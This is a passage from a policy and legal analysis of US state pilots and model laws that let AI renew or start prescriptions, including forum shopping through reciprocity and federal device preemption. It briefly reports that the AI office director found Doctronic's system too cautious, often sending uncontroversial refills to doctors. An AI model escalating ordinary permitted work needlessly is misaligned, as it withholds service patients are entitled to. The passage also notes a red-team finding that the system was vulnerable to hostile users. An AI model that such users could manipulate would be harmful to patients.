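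Reviews on this scale, like the earlier 500-case trial, could easily miss rare faults. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients, there would be a 78% chance of no such mistake among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of none in the first two phases combined. From the second phase on, a patient could also be taking the drug before a physician had looked at the case.

### The medical board's letter

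The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The proposal attached to the agreement included a promise to share performance results with the state medical board and described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues found out about the pilot from news coverage of the launch (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He summed up the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

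Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter dated 20 April (Perrone says March) asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

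The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it incorporated many of their suggestions. The directors saw no reason to stop because physicians were still approving every renewal. They noted that the board's role was advisory, invited it to review the data and future proposals, and complained that its members should have acted in a public meeting.

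The reply addresses the concern about immediate danger, but the board also objected to the later phases, when no doctor would review most renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians made this point in a joint letter to Smith, arguing that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use without them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become intermittent.

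### What the AI doesn't know about the patient

Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a hospital discharge note telling the patient to stop taking a tablet. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's full health record. It conceded that missing information matters most in long-term care, the kind of care the pilot covers. An emergency doctor without the record can at least examine the patient.

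The office still decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. Doctronic would recommend that patients share them or book a free telehealth visit, and would record the reason if they declined. The office argued that clinicians already often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill, typically 30 days' supply, without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring records could exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

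These are fair comparisons, but the argument also depends on the claim that the list had already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. The memorandum itself weakens that claim, because it gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are relevant, and both were on the list. For three blood thinners and related drugs, the office proposed that Doctronic ask about bleeding before every refill, have current laboratory results on file and send the patient to a physician at about day 90. It also proposed a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and removing flecainide from the list.

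Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised some of these concerns. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from the drug list. This suggests that consulting the boards before launch would have changed the list sooner.

The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient reading those terms would have had little idea that the agreement preserved the right to sue. Four months after the public launch, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

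### Early results

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to classify the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed, and every reported case fell under "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team, testers who try to make a system misbehave, had found that the system was potentially vulnerable to users with hostile intent. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops would block controlled drugs. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit belonged to later phases.

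In data from the first five months, published in May, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the other 28% to a physician. So in roughly six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal and the physician disagreed. The physician may have been wrong in some of those cases, and none of the cases in the earlier status report was graded as serious. But in the third phase, most such renewals would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them.

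The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun its own review. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Perrone in July that the system had been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. If he is right, the system's autonomy brings less benefit than the company hopes, but its caution also makes the early phases safer.

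The main evidence before launch was a study by company scientists covering 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deseret News (2026) reported the second figure as 99% in its launch coverage. The study tested whether the AI could diagnose new complaints. To renew a prescription, the AI must judge whether a drug that someone else chose months ago is still right, which may depend on test results the patient has forgotten or never saw. The pilot's 91% figure measures that task more directly.

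### Who sets the benchmarks

Bressman describes an emerging pattern in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are good enough, and deploy while promising to study performance later. Before anyone uses an AI on patients, he would measure its tendency to invent facts, agree too readily with the patient and fail unpredictably. He told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills in advance and that officials were "accepting the company's word on good faith".

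The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rejects the charge. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company may propose benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from clinicians, before anyone signs an agreement. Outside clinicians review proposals, and the office publishes the agreements and audits the companies' key figures. More broadly, the state argues that a small, reversible trial lets it find out whether a rule still makes sense. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the trial would produce "a robust evidentiary case" for best practice and that it would be illegal without the waiver. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* is also fairly favourable, calling the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

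Bressman has the stronger argument about Doctronic's agreement. Doctronic proposed the safety protocol, which is attached to the contract as a schedule. The protocol lists what the company will measure, such as how often the AI agrees with physicians, but sets no score that the AI must reach before physicians stop checking its decisions in advance. The state could refuse to let the pilot move to its next stage, but officials would have to judge the results without a set standard for what counts as good or bad.

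The office later tightened the rule for moving to the second phase. The AI now moves one medication group at a time, after 250 renewals in that group, and the office must approve each move. Under the earlier rule, the 250 patients were spread over 190 drugs and might have included hardly any on blood thinners. The original list sorts drugs under at least nine headings, so if the office uses those as its groups, physicians will check more than 2,000 renewals in advance across the whole list.

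### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health, another start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its AI can start a treatment, which Doctronic's cannot. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The AI rates the severity of their acne and can choose only from a short list of creams and gels.

The system must also refuse or hand off anyone who is under 18, has severe acne, or is pregnant or breastfeeding. It cannot prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects.

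| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve in advance | First 250 patients; later, 250 renewals in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | About the next 500 |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Score needed to advance | None in the signed agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

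According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and review is weekly in the second. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes approval by one physician in the first stage and daily review in the second. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the system to full physician review.

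A 95% threshold can screen out weaker systems even with few patients. If physicians agreed with the AI only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. The threshold is a poor check for rare errors, which 100 cases would probably miss. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement from earlier cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

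Boyd told KSL that members of the medical board helped develop this pilot, and the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with his office. Utah seems to have learned from its first attempt. As a result, it is a little odd that an AI prescribing acne cream has to meet a stricter written standard than the first agreement set for one renewing blood thinners.

Utah has also agreed to pilots with Legion Health and August AI for refills and with Expect Fitness for pelvic floor physical therapy. None of these agreements settles the federal questions that Gerke raised about Doctronic, and she told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same questions.

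### "Doctor, not device"

Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored the law behind Utah's waivers. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), he said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device", meaning that automation should support human judgement. The phrase also fits the legal position the pilot depends on, that renewing a prescription is medical practice and so a matter for the states. Doctronic's executives share that view, but on Bressman's reading, FDA guidance makes the software a device.

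The FDA has not acted on that reading. According to Dinsmore, the agency declined to comment on the programme because it was outside its purview. A spokesperson told Perrone in July that the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation". Perrone describes its approach as hands-off. Doctronic's executives told Fierce Healthcare they had spoken to officials at the FDA's parent department, but they wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company tried not to get "too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

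Utah does not treat the AI as a doctor either. The AI took no examination and holds no licence, and the medical board cannot discipline it. The state's January announcement called Doctronic the first AI "to legally prescribe routine refills", but the office says in its FAQ that a licensed physician issues every order, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. In the later phases, the physician named on a prescription may never have seen the case.

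Naming a clinician on each renewal gives the pharmacist a human prescriber, which section 503(b) appears to require, and gives an injured patient someone to sue. It does less for professional discipline. According to the office's FAQ, the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", but the signed agreement suspends enforcement against clinicians whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. A doctor who signs refills without reading them would normally risk discipline, but under the waiver the division has promised not to pursue it.

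So the FDA can regard the pilot as medical practice, and Utah can regard any device question as a matter between Doctronic and the FDA. Each position is defensible, but together they let the system reach patients without anyone testing it by the standards for either a device or a doctor. Utah instead applied a third standard that it wrote with Doctronic.

### Which step dual approval would have changed

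If H.R. 238, which would require both a state statute and federal clearance, had been law in October 2025, Utah's waiver probably wouldn't have counted as statutory authorization. The legislature would have had to authorize AI to prescribe particular drugs, and the medical board could have objected in public before the vote. But the bill wouldn't have required anyone to consult the board, and the legislature could have left the detailed decisions to the same AI office.

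The first phase might have gone ahead much as it did. A physician approved every renewal, so the AI did not need to count as a practitioner and might have qualified as decision support. Doctronic could have collected its agreement rates and sent them to both regulators.

Dual approval would have made the most difference at the second phase, when the AI sends renewals to pharmacies itself. Utah's office can allow that step without hearing from the FDA, so the company can proceed even if the FDA does nothing. Under dual approval, physicians would keep reviewing the AI's renewals until the FDA also approved the step. The FDA would have to judge evidence on renewals and would probably give little weight to a study of urgent-care diagnoses. It might also have asked about missing laboratory results before the AI first renewed a blood thinner without physician review.

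Federal review would not have replaced everything Utah did. Federal device reviewers have no obvious reason to examine a malpractice disclaimer in the terms of service, or whether a rural patient can find a doctor. Utah considered both, though it got to the disclaimer late.

Dual approval would have drawbacks here too. Patients who can't get an appointment would wait longer for a service whose reported disagreements have so far been minor, and the state would learn nothing about unsupervised renewals until the FDA had ruled. Dual approval would also require the FDA to accept jurisdiction. If the agency maintained that AI prescribing was outside its purview, Doctronic could meet all of Utah's requirements and still have no way to get federal approval.

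## How a developer could choose the easiest state

Utah's waiver lets Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. To do the same in Ohio, the company would need Ohio's permission, because states regulate care where the patient is. When an approval applies only in the state that grants it, a lenient state mainly puts its own residents at risk. Under reciprocity, however, other states agree in advance to accept that state's approvals. A developer could then apply first to the state most likely to approve its system and use that licence to enter the others, a tactic lawyers call forum shopping.

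A simplified example shows how far this could lower standards. Suppose regulators judge Tern, the hypothetical blood-pressure prescriber, only by the percentage of test cases in which a panel of doctors accepts its decision. Ohio requires 98%, Washington 96% and Idaho 90%. Where the law also requires FDA approval, the FDA's minimum is 94%.

| Rule | Score needed in Ohio | In Washington | In Idaho |
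|---|---|---|---|
| State approval only, no reciprocity | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| State approval only, full reciprocity | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| State and federal approval, no reciprocity | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| State and federal approval, full reciprocity | 94 | 94 | 94 |

Under full reciprocity, each state accepts every other state's approval, so the lowest state standard becomes the national one. Also requiring federal approval keeps the standard from falling below 94, but Ohio still can't enforce its own standard of 98.

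A state also has less reason to be careful when its decisions apply elsewhere. Idaho has about two million residents, under 1% of the US population. If every state had to accept Idaho's licences, nearly all the patients exposed to a bad decision would live in other states, while Idaho would keep the application fees and any jobs the company brought.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

No state appears to have enacted reciprocity for AI clinicians. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (August 2026), which is version 2.0 of the model act, contains the most detailed plan for it. A state that adopted the act would license companies whose AI treats patients. Each licence would have a class, based on the legal basis for the service, and a modifier from L0 to L3, based on how far the AI acts alone. Tern would need L3, which would let it order any prescription drug within its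 approved scope except controlled drugs.

Class A covers services that a state regulates as medical practice and that "do not rely on FDA clearance or approval" to be lawful. The act compares them to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. The comparison has some legal support, because in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated such tests as devices. It is weaker for software, because Congress has specified which medical software falls outside device law, and an autonomous prescriber does not meet those conditions. The act also disclaims any power to authorize what federal law expressly prohibits, so a Class A company would have the state's permission but still risk violating federal law.

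Class B is for AI that the FDA has cleared, approved or authorized. Clearance for a specific use makes the company automatically eligible for a state licence for that use. The state can add reporting duties, audits or a limited pilot area, but only so far as federal law allows, and it must align them with the federal requirements as closely as practicable. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis.

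One product may already be close to Class B. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance in June for an AI that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their clinician. The clearance was reportedly the first for a product with a patient-facing language model. The FDA said in July that it had authorized no AI chatbots, so the clearance may cover the dosing function and not the conversation. A state with the Cicero act would have to treat UpDoc as eligible for a licence because of that clearance, whatever its exact scope.

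The act also gives the state 30 days to tell a company that its application is incomplete. After that, the application counts as complete and the state has 90 days to decide. If the office did nothing, the applicant would therefore get the automatic provisional licence after 120 days, based on the company's sworn attestation. That licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, which limits the damage, but an office too busy to read the application in the first four months may still not have read it by the end of those 90 days.

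### How a licence would travel

The act's reciprocity clause lets a company with a provisional licence in one state apply for recognition in another state's sandbox if the second state considers the two sandboxes substantially similar. The act goes further for full licences, which the head of the state's licensing division "shall grant" to a company that holds an unrestricted authorization for a similar service elsewhere. The official may refuse only if the first state's framework is materially less protective than the act, the company is not in good standing, or the company wants to do more than the first state allowed.

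The comparison of frameworks would do little to stop forum shopping among states that had all adopted the act. Their laws would be almost identical, so none would be less protective on paper, and the clause does not cover how carefully the first state applied its law. Suppose Tern's maker applies to the state with the most accommodating director. New licences are normally provisional for two years, but the director can convert one to a full licence early if the company has clearly met its benchmarks. The company can then enter the other states without repeating the trial period. Their directors may ask for documents and impose reasonable conditions, but they can refuse only on one of the listed grounds.

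The act has no matching rule for revocation. If the first state later revokes Tern's licence, the licences that other states granted based on it remain in force until each state acts.

The model act also makes it harder for any state to tighten its rules. A rule that materially restricts the AI's scope or creates a new barrier to entry needs the votes of two-thirds of an advisory board, plus written findings that it is the least restrictive way to address a proven safety risk. Loosening a rule requires no such vote. The governor appoints the board's nine members and can dismiss them at will. Four are clinicians, one is a member of the public, and four have expertise in fields such as health technology. Because such a rule needs six votes, the last four can block it even if every clinician and the public member support it.

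An earlier version of the act, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* from January, would have put an independent 11-member board in charge of regulating the companies. In the August version, the director makes the decisions and the board advises, but the board keeps its veto over restrictions.

Other clauses favour approval. No other licensing board may stop professionals from relying on a licensed AI, so a medical board with Utah's concerns could not tell doctors to avoid it. The state must presume that AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a "specific, data-backed safety risk". There is little data on a new system, so gaps in the evidence would tend to help the applicant.

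The act requires companies to carry malpractice insurance, report serious events, file annual performance data and meet benchmarks based on a reasonably prudent human clinician. They must also keep every version of their algorithm for two years so that auditors can replay a decision, but this rule exempts third-party models that the company cannot inspect, and many of these products would use such models. During the trial period a director can cap the number of patients or confine the service to certain counties. Those limits do not apply to a patient who consents and has a doctor's referral or attestation showing, for example, that they live in an area short of clinicians or have several chronic conditions. Many people with high blood pressure would qualify for this exemption.

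### Shortages, professional interests and accountability

The institute argues that delay harms patients as surely as a bad approval does, because rural hospitals are closing, specialists are scarce and some patients cannot find a doctor. It expects people to use AI for medical advice whatever legislators do, and says a licence at least brings that use into a system with insurance, audits and someone to sue. It notes that nurse practitioners and physician assistants also entered medicine through supervised practice. It defends the two-thirds rule as protection against professions that would use safety rules to keep out competitors, and the history of occupational licensing gives that worry some basis.

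The Cicero Institute has pitched the act differently to different readers. Its July memo, also called *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), offers states licensure as an alternative to the restrictions in California, Colorado and Illinois. Its January memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), tells investors and start-ups that they could deploy highly autonomous products "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". The January pitch would appeal most to a company choosing where to apply.

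AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from a teachers' union that also represents nurses, reports objections from doctors and nurses. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, argues that AI providers would worsen the shortage because fewer doctors would choose primary care. Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, fears that hospitals would have one more reason not to invest in safe staffing. The union also worries that employers could use the act's language against protectionism to challenge staffing requirements. That reading seems too broad, since the clause limits rules adopted under the act and hospital staffing laws are separate. Massey's claim that nobody would be accountable is also overstated, because the act makes the company liable to its patients. But it caps damages for pain and suffering during the trial period, unless the company was grossly negligent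 or worse.

Another objection is scale. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports the view of Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, that an AI agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in one day than any licensed clinician. This weakens the comparison with nurse practitioners, because a state that wrongly licenses a nurse puts that nurse's patients at risk, but one that wrongly licenses Tern could, with reciprocity, put patients across the country at risk within weeks.

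### What happened to the bills

Legislators in two states took up versions of the act in 2026, but neither bill reached a floor vote. The first, the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), came on 18 March and had the same licence classes, reciprocity clause and automatic provisional licences as the model act. Its board would have had 11 members, so a restriction would have needed eight votes, and the four technical members could again have blocked it.

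An Iowa House panel advanced the bill, but the institute's lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Dennis Tibben, who represents independent physicians, wanted a trained human as a safety check while the models are so new. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) lists a House Appropriations Committee meeting on 1 April as the last action.

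Idaho legislators introduced H 945 on 25 March, and Tim Frost of Cicero Action presented it to the Idaho House Business Committee on 27 March. The committee's *Minutes* (2026) record questions about human oversight, hacking and technical expertise on the new board, followed by a voice vote to hold the bill. People who dislike regulation also opposed it. Miller's *House Bill 945* (2026), an assessment for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, gave the bill a score of minus six, partly because it would create a new government board.

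These outcomes are weak evidence about the idea's prospects, because both bills arrived late in the session. Legislators elsewhere can already use the text, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators, posted an almost identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its task force to debate and vote on. Montana could be the next state to see a bill, according to AFT, and Nonalgorithmic reports that lobbyists are organizing campaigns in several states for the 2027 sessions.

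Several states also have sandboxes, but none of them is a licence to practise medicine. Texas opened one for AI in January 2026, and Manatt Health found no public report of anyone using it by the middle of that year. Arizona's and Wyoming's are general programmes for new products and financial technology that predate the current interest in AI. Connecticut has gone furthest towards linking such programmes, with a 2026 law that requires officials to plan an AI sandbox by January 2028 and to assess whether several states could run one with reciprocal access.

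### States that restrict clinical AI

Many states have moved in the opposite direction, especially on therapy. Illinois passed the model for these laws in 2025, and Colorado and Maine followed in 2026. According to Manatt Health, their laws let a licensed therapist use AI for administrative or supplementary work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A company with a Class C licence from a Cicero state could offer a therapy service there that would be illegal in Illinois. The licence would not let the company serve patients in Illinois unless Illinois law provided for reciprocity.

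States are hard to sort into lenient and strict ones. Arizona has had a sandbox since 2018, but from January 2027 its behavioural health board will require professionals to obtain and document consent before using AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Idaho held H 945 in committee and enacted a law that bars chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. Even Utah may become stricter. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law from 24 November that sorts clinical AI by when a clinician sees its work.

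Utah's draft calls a system assistive if it takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, and directive if it acts first under an approved written protocol. A system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review would be "integrated autonomous". Meaningful review requires a provider to evaluate the output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, so quickly clicking through a list of renewals probably wouldn't count. The company would be liable as a health care provider, with no protection from malpractice claims, whereas the Cicero act caps some damages.

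State legislation on AI in health care is growing quickly. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed state bills from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI in mental health care. Eleven states had enacted 20 of them. Only two of the 143 dealt with prescribing, and twelve states, including Idaho, Iowa, Arizona and Wyoming, had no relevant bill. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that governors in 22 states signed 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026. A developer looking for an easy state therefore has more variety to choose from each year, but more states have also ruled out particular uses.

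### Doctors and banks that changed regulators

No AI company has yet moved between state licences, but doctors and banks have long been able to choose among regulators. A doctor may hold licences in several states. Discipline in one does not automatically end the others, and states share information poorly. In 2018, an investigation by the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and MedPage Today found at least 500 doctors who held a clean licence in one state although another state had publicly disciplined them. Some boards may have looked at the case and disagreed with the punishment, while others may never have acted on information they could have found.

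The National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990, only partly closes this gap. Hospitals must check it when they take on a doctor, but state boards do not have to, and a report does not require another board to act. A data bank for AI would be more useful in one respect, because a fault found in Tern in Ohio probably exists everywhere Tern is used. Device makers already report serious malfunctions to the FDA, but those reports might not cover Class A services, which the Cicero act treats as outside device law.

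Doctors also have a form of reciprocity, the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which began operating in 2017 and which more than 40 states have joined. It is much more cautious than the Cicero act. Doctors qualify only if they have a clean disciplinary record, are certified in a specialty and passed the licensing examination within three attempts, which is stricter than many states' ordinary rules. Each state still issues its own licence. If a doctor's home state suspends or revokes their licence, the same happens automatically to their other compact licences. Because the compact speeds up entry only for doctors whom almost any state would accept, it gives them little reason to seek out a lenient state.

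Banks have a choice closer to the one reciprocity would give AI developers. A US bank can hold a national or state charter and switch between them. The agencies that issue charters depend largely on fees from the banks they supervise. The Cicero act would also fund AI licensing through fees, and would end the state's start-up money once the fees cover the cost of licensing.

In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier on lenders. Less than a year later it agreed to a rescue by Bank of America. The move let Countrywide leave its supervisor when it most needed closer supervision, though it did not cause the collapse, because the company had already made most of its bad loans. In 2010 Congress abolished the thrift office and barred banks under serious enforcement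 orders from switching charters unless their existing regulator accepts a plan to fix the problem.

Broader studies of banks that switch regulators have mixed findings. The Federal Reserve economist Marcelo Rezende found in 2014 that banks received better supervisory ratings after they switched charters, and concluded that supervisors compete for banks by rating newcomers generously. Examiners from different agencies also rate the same bank differently even when it keeps its charter, so some banks know which agency is likely to be more lenient. But an earlier study by Richard Rosen, another Federal Reserve economist, found that banks that switched mostly earned more afterwards without becoming clearly riskier, which suggests that many moved for ordinary business reasons. AI companies would probably behave similarly, with most choosing a state for its speed or clarity and a few because they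 expected trouble elsewhere. Congress aimed its rule on troubled banks at those that switched for the second reason.

### Whether a federal approval would stop the race

Suppose Congress passed H.R. 238 and many states adopted the Cicero act. A Class A licence would no longer be enough for Tern to prescribe, because the federal bill also requires the FDA's permission, so Tern's maker would gain much less from finding an easy state. Once the FDA had cleared Tern for prescribing, though, every state with the act would have to treat it as eligible for Class B. Each state could add conditions but could no longer decide for itself whether Tern was good enough.

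H.R. 238 would not prevent this. It requires authorization under "a statute of the State involved" but does not require the state to have examined anything. If Ohio's own statute required officials to accept Idaho's licences, Tern's authorization in Ohio would still come from an Ohio statute. The federal requirement would therefore limit how far standards could fall, as in the table at the start of this section, but would not stop them from falling.

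The cap would be lower than the table suggests if the FDA and the states looked for different faults. Suppose the FDA tests whether Tern picks a sensible drug and dose. Ohio also requires a kidney test within the past year before Tern renews certain drugs, and Idaho does not. If Ohio must honour Idaho's licence, its kidney-test rule may disappear, with no federal rule to replace it. Ohio's director could try to attach the requirement to Tern's licence as a reasonable condition, but making it a condition for every company would need the two-thirds vote. Reciprocity would do the most harm to the state checks that the FDA does not duplicate, which are the reason to have a second approval.

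There is still a serious case for letting states compete, because nobody yet knows how good an autonomous system must be. At a conference reported by Tanner, Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said that "we don't know the answer". If all states had waited for an agreed standard, there would be no results from Utah to debate. Competition also exposes mistakes that could stay hidden under a single regulator. When a state rejects a safe system, its patients learn what they missed only if a neighbouring state has allowed it.

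Separate approvals also have a drawback that grows with the number of states. If 50 states each independently rejected 10% of safe systems, only about one safe system in 200 would win approval from all of them on the first attempt. The developer of a safe system could spend years on applications, and small states would pay to repeat reviews that larger states had already done.

The argument from experiment supports different rules in different states better than it supports automatic recognition. Utah's trial is informative partly because other states have not copied it and can serve as a comparison. If one approval applied in every state, that comparison would be lost and a mistake would affect every state at once. States could keep most of the savings by sharing test results and applications, as Connecticut's plan might allow, while still making their own decisions. States that want to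 recognize a full licence could wait until the first state has published two years of results, with no early conversion. They could also adopt the rule from the doctors' compact that a revocation in the home state takes effect everywhere.

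## When federal approval displaces a state's refusal

Ohio can refuse to recognize Idaho's licence for Tern and insist on its own test, but refusing to accept an FDA decision is harder because federal law can deprive the refusal of legal force. Federal law has done this for medical devices since 1976, when Congress overrode a state approval system much like the one that dual approval would require.

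### California's approval law and the 1976 clause

By 1976, thirteen state statutes dealt with medical devices, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The most comprehensive was California's Sherman Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Law, which from 1970 required state approval of all new devices, good manufacturing practices, and factory inspections. The state applied the law to intrauterine contraceptives, which needed its clearance. About 2.2 million American women used one of these, the Dalkon Shield, between 1970 and 1974, and by mid-1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths.

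Congress overrode such laws in 1976 with a clause that is now section 360k of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *State and local requirements respecting devices*. It bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones on safety, effectiveness, or any other matter that the federal requirement covers.

Most of the litigation since then has concerned the word "requirement". If the FDA has let a device onto the market without requiring anything specific of it, there is no federal requirement for a state rule to differ from. The FDA took this view in *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, under which a state rule is preempted only by a federal requirement specific to the device.

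The regulation also lists state rules that the clause does not displace. A state can license doctors, pharmacists and people in related occupations, and apply general laws, such as electrical codes, that cover other products too. It can also set terms in its own purchasing contracts and decide what its Medicaid programme, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, will pay for. A state that distrusts an FDA-approved AI could therefore keep it out of state hospitals without banning it.

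General state laws can apply to medical devices despite the clause. According to FindLaw's *Regulatory Preemption of Medical Devices*, a federal appeals court held in 1996 that the clause did not displace California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A state law requiring every automated system, medical or not, to tell people they are dealing with a machine would have a similar defence.

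### Exemptions for stricter states

The FDA can exempt stricter or locally necessary state rules from federal preemption, which lets states keep some of their own requirements. The House committee report on the 1976 bill cited California's statute as an example of requirements that the government should allow to continue. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, took this as evidence that Congress wanted to put state approval systems under the FDA's control rather than end them all.

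According to the 1980 Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA refused to exempt eight sections of California's Sherman Law as they applied to devices. Those eight do not include the law's approval provisions, which the justices cited in *Riegel* as sections 26670 to 26693. But no exemption for those provisions appears either, and all 22 exemptions in force in 1995 concerned the sale of hearing aids. Without an exemption, California could not apply its own approval test to a device that already had specific federal requirements.

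A state must enact its rule before it can apply for an exemption. The FDA then publishes a proposed decision, offers a chance to request a hearing and issues a final rule, with no deadline for any of these steps. Even a stricter state rule can be refused an exemption, because the FDA cannot grant one that it considers against the interest of public health, "taking into account the potential burden on interstate commerce".

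In June 1978, Massachusetts asked the FDA to exempt its hearing-aid law from federal preemption. The FDA proposed denying the request in April 1979 and did so in October 1980, except for the law's requirement that children have a hearing test. According to a court opinion published by the LSU Law Center, Massachusetts argued that the FDA had no power to add the public-health test and had applied its standards arbitrarily. The public-health test is still in the regulation.

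As of June 2026, the FDA's list contained no exemptions, only the refusal to California. If Ohio applied to keep its own accuracy standard for AI prescribers and the FDA took as long as it did over hearing aids, Ohio would wait 28 months for a decision. By then Tern's maker might have replaced the model several times. Ohio could first ask for an advisory opinion on a draft law, which might keep it from enacting a rule it could not enforce.

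### Lohr, Buckman and Riegel

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in December 1990. Her doctor suspected the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Its maker, Medtronic, had put it on the market in 1982 through a 510(k), and when Lohr sued in Florida, the company argued that the 1976 clause barred her claims. The Supreme Court let all of them go ahead in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

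The justices reasoned that the FDA had set no design requirement for Florida law to contradict. In 1982 the agency had found the lead equivalent to older ones but had never formally reviewed the design for safety, and it warned Medtronic by letter not to suggest otherwise. A 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours at the time, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. Federal rules on manufacturing and labelling did apply, but they covered devices in general, as did Florida's duty to take reasonable care. The justices added that a state may award damages for breaking a duty that matches a federal one.

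Justice Stephen Breyer, whose vote was needed for a majority on some points, thought that a lawsuit could still be a state "requirement". He imagined a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing aid component. He reasoned that if a state agency could not demand a one-inch wire, a jury should not be able to hold a company liable for failing to use one.

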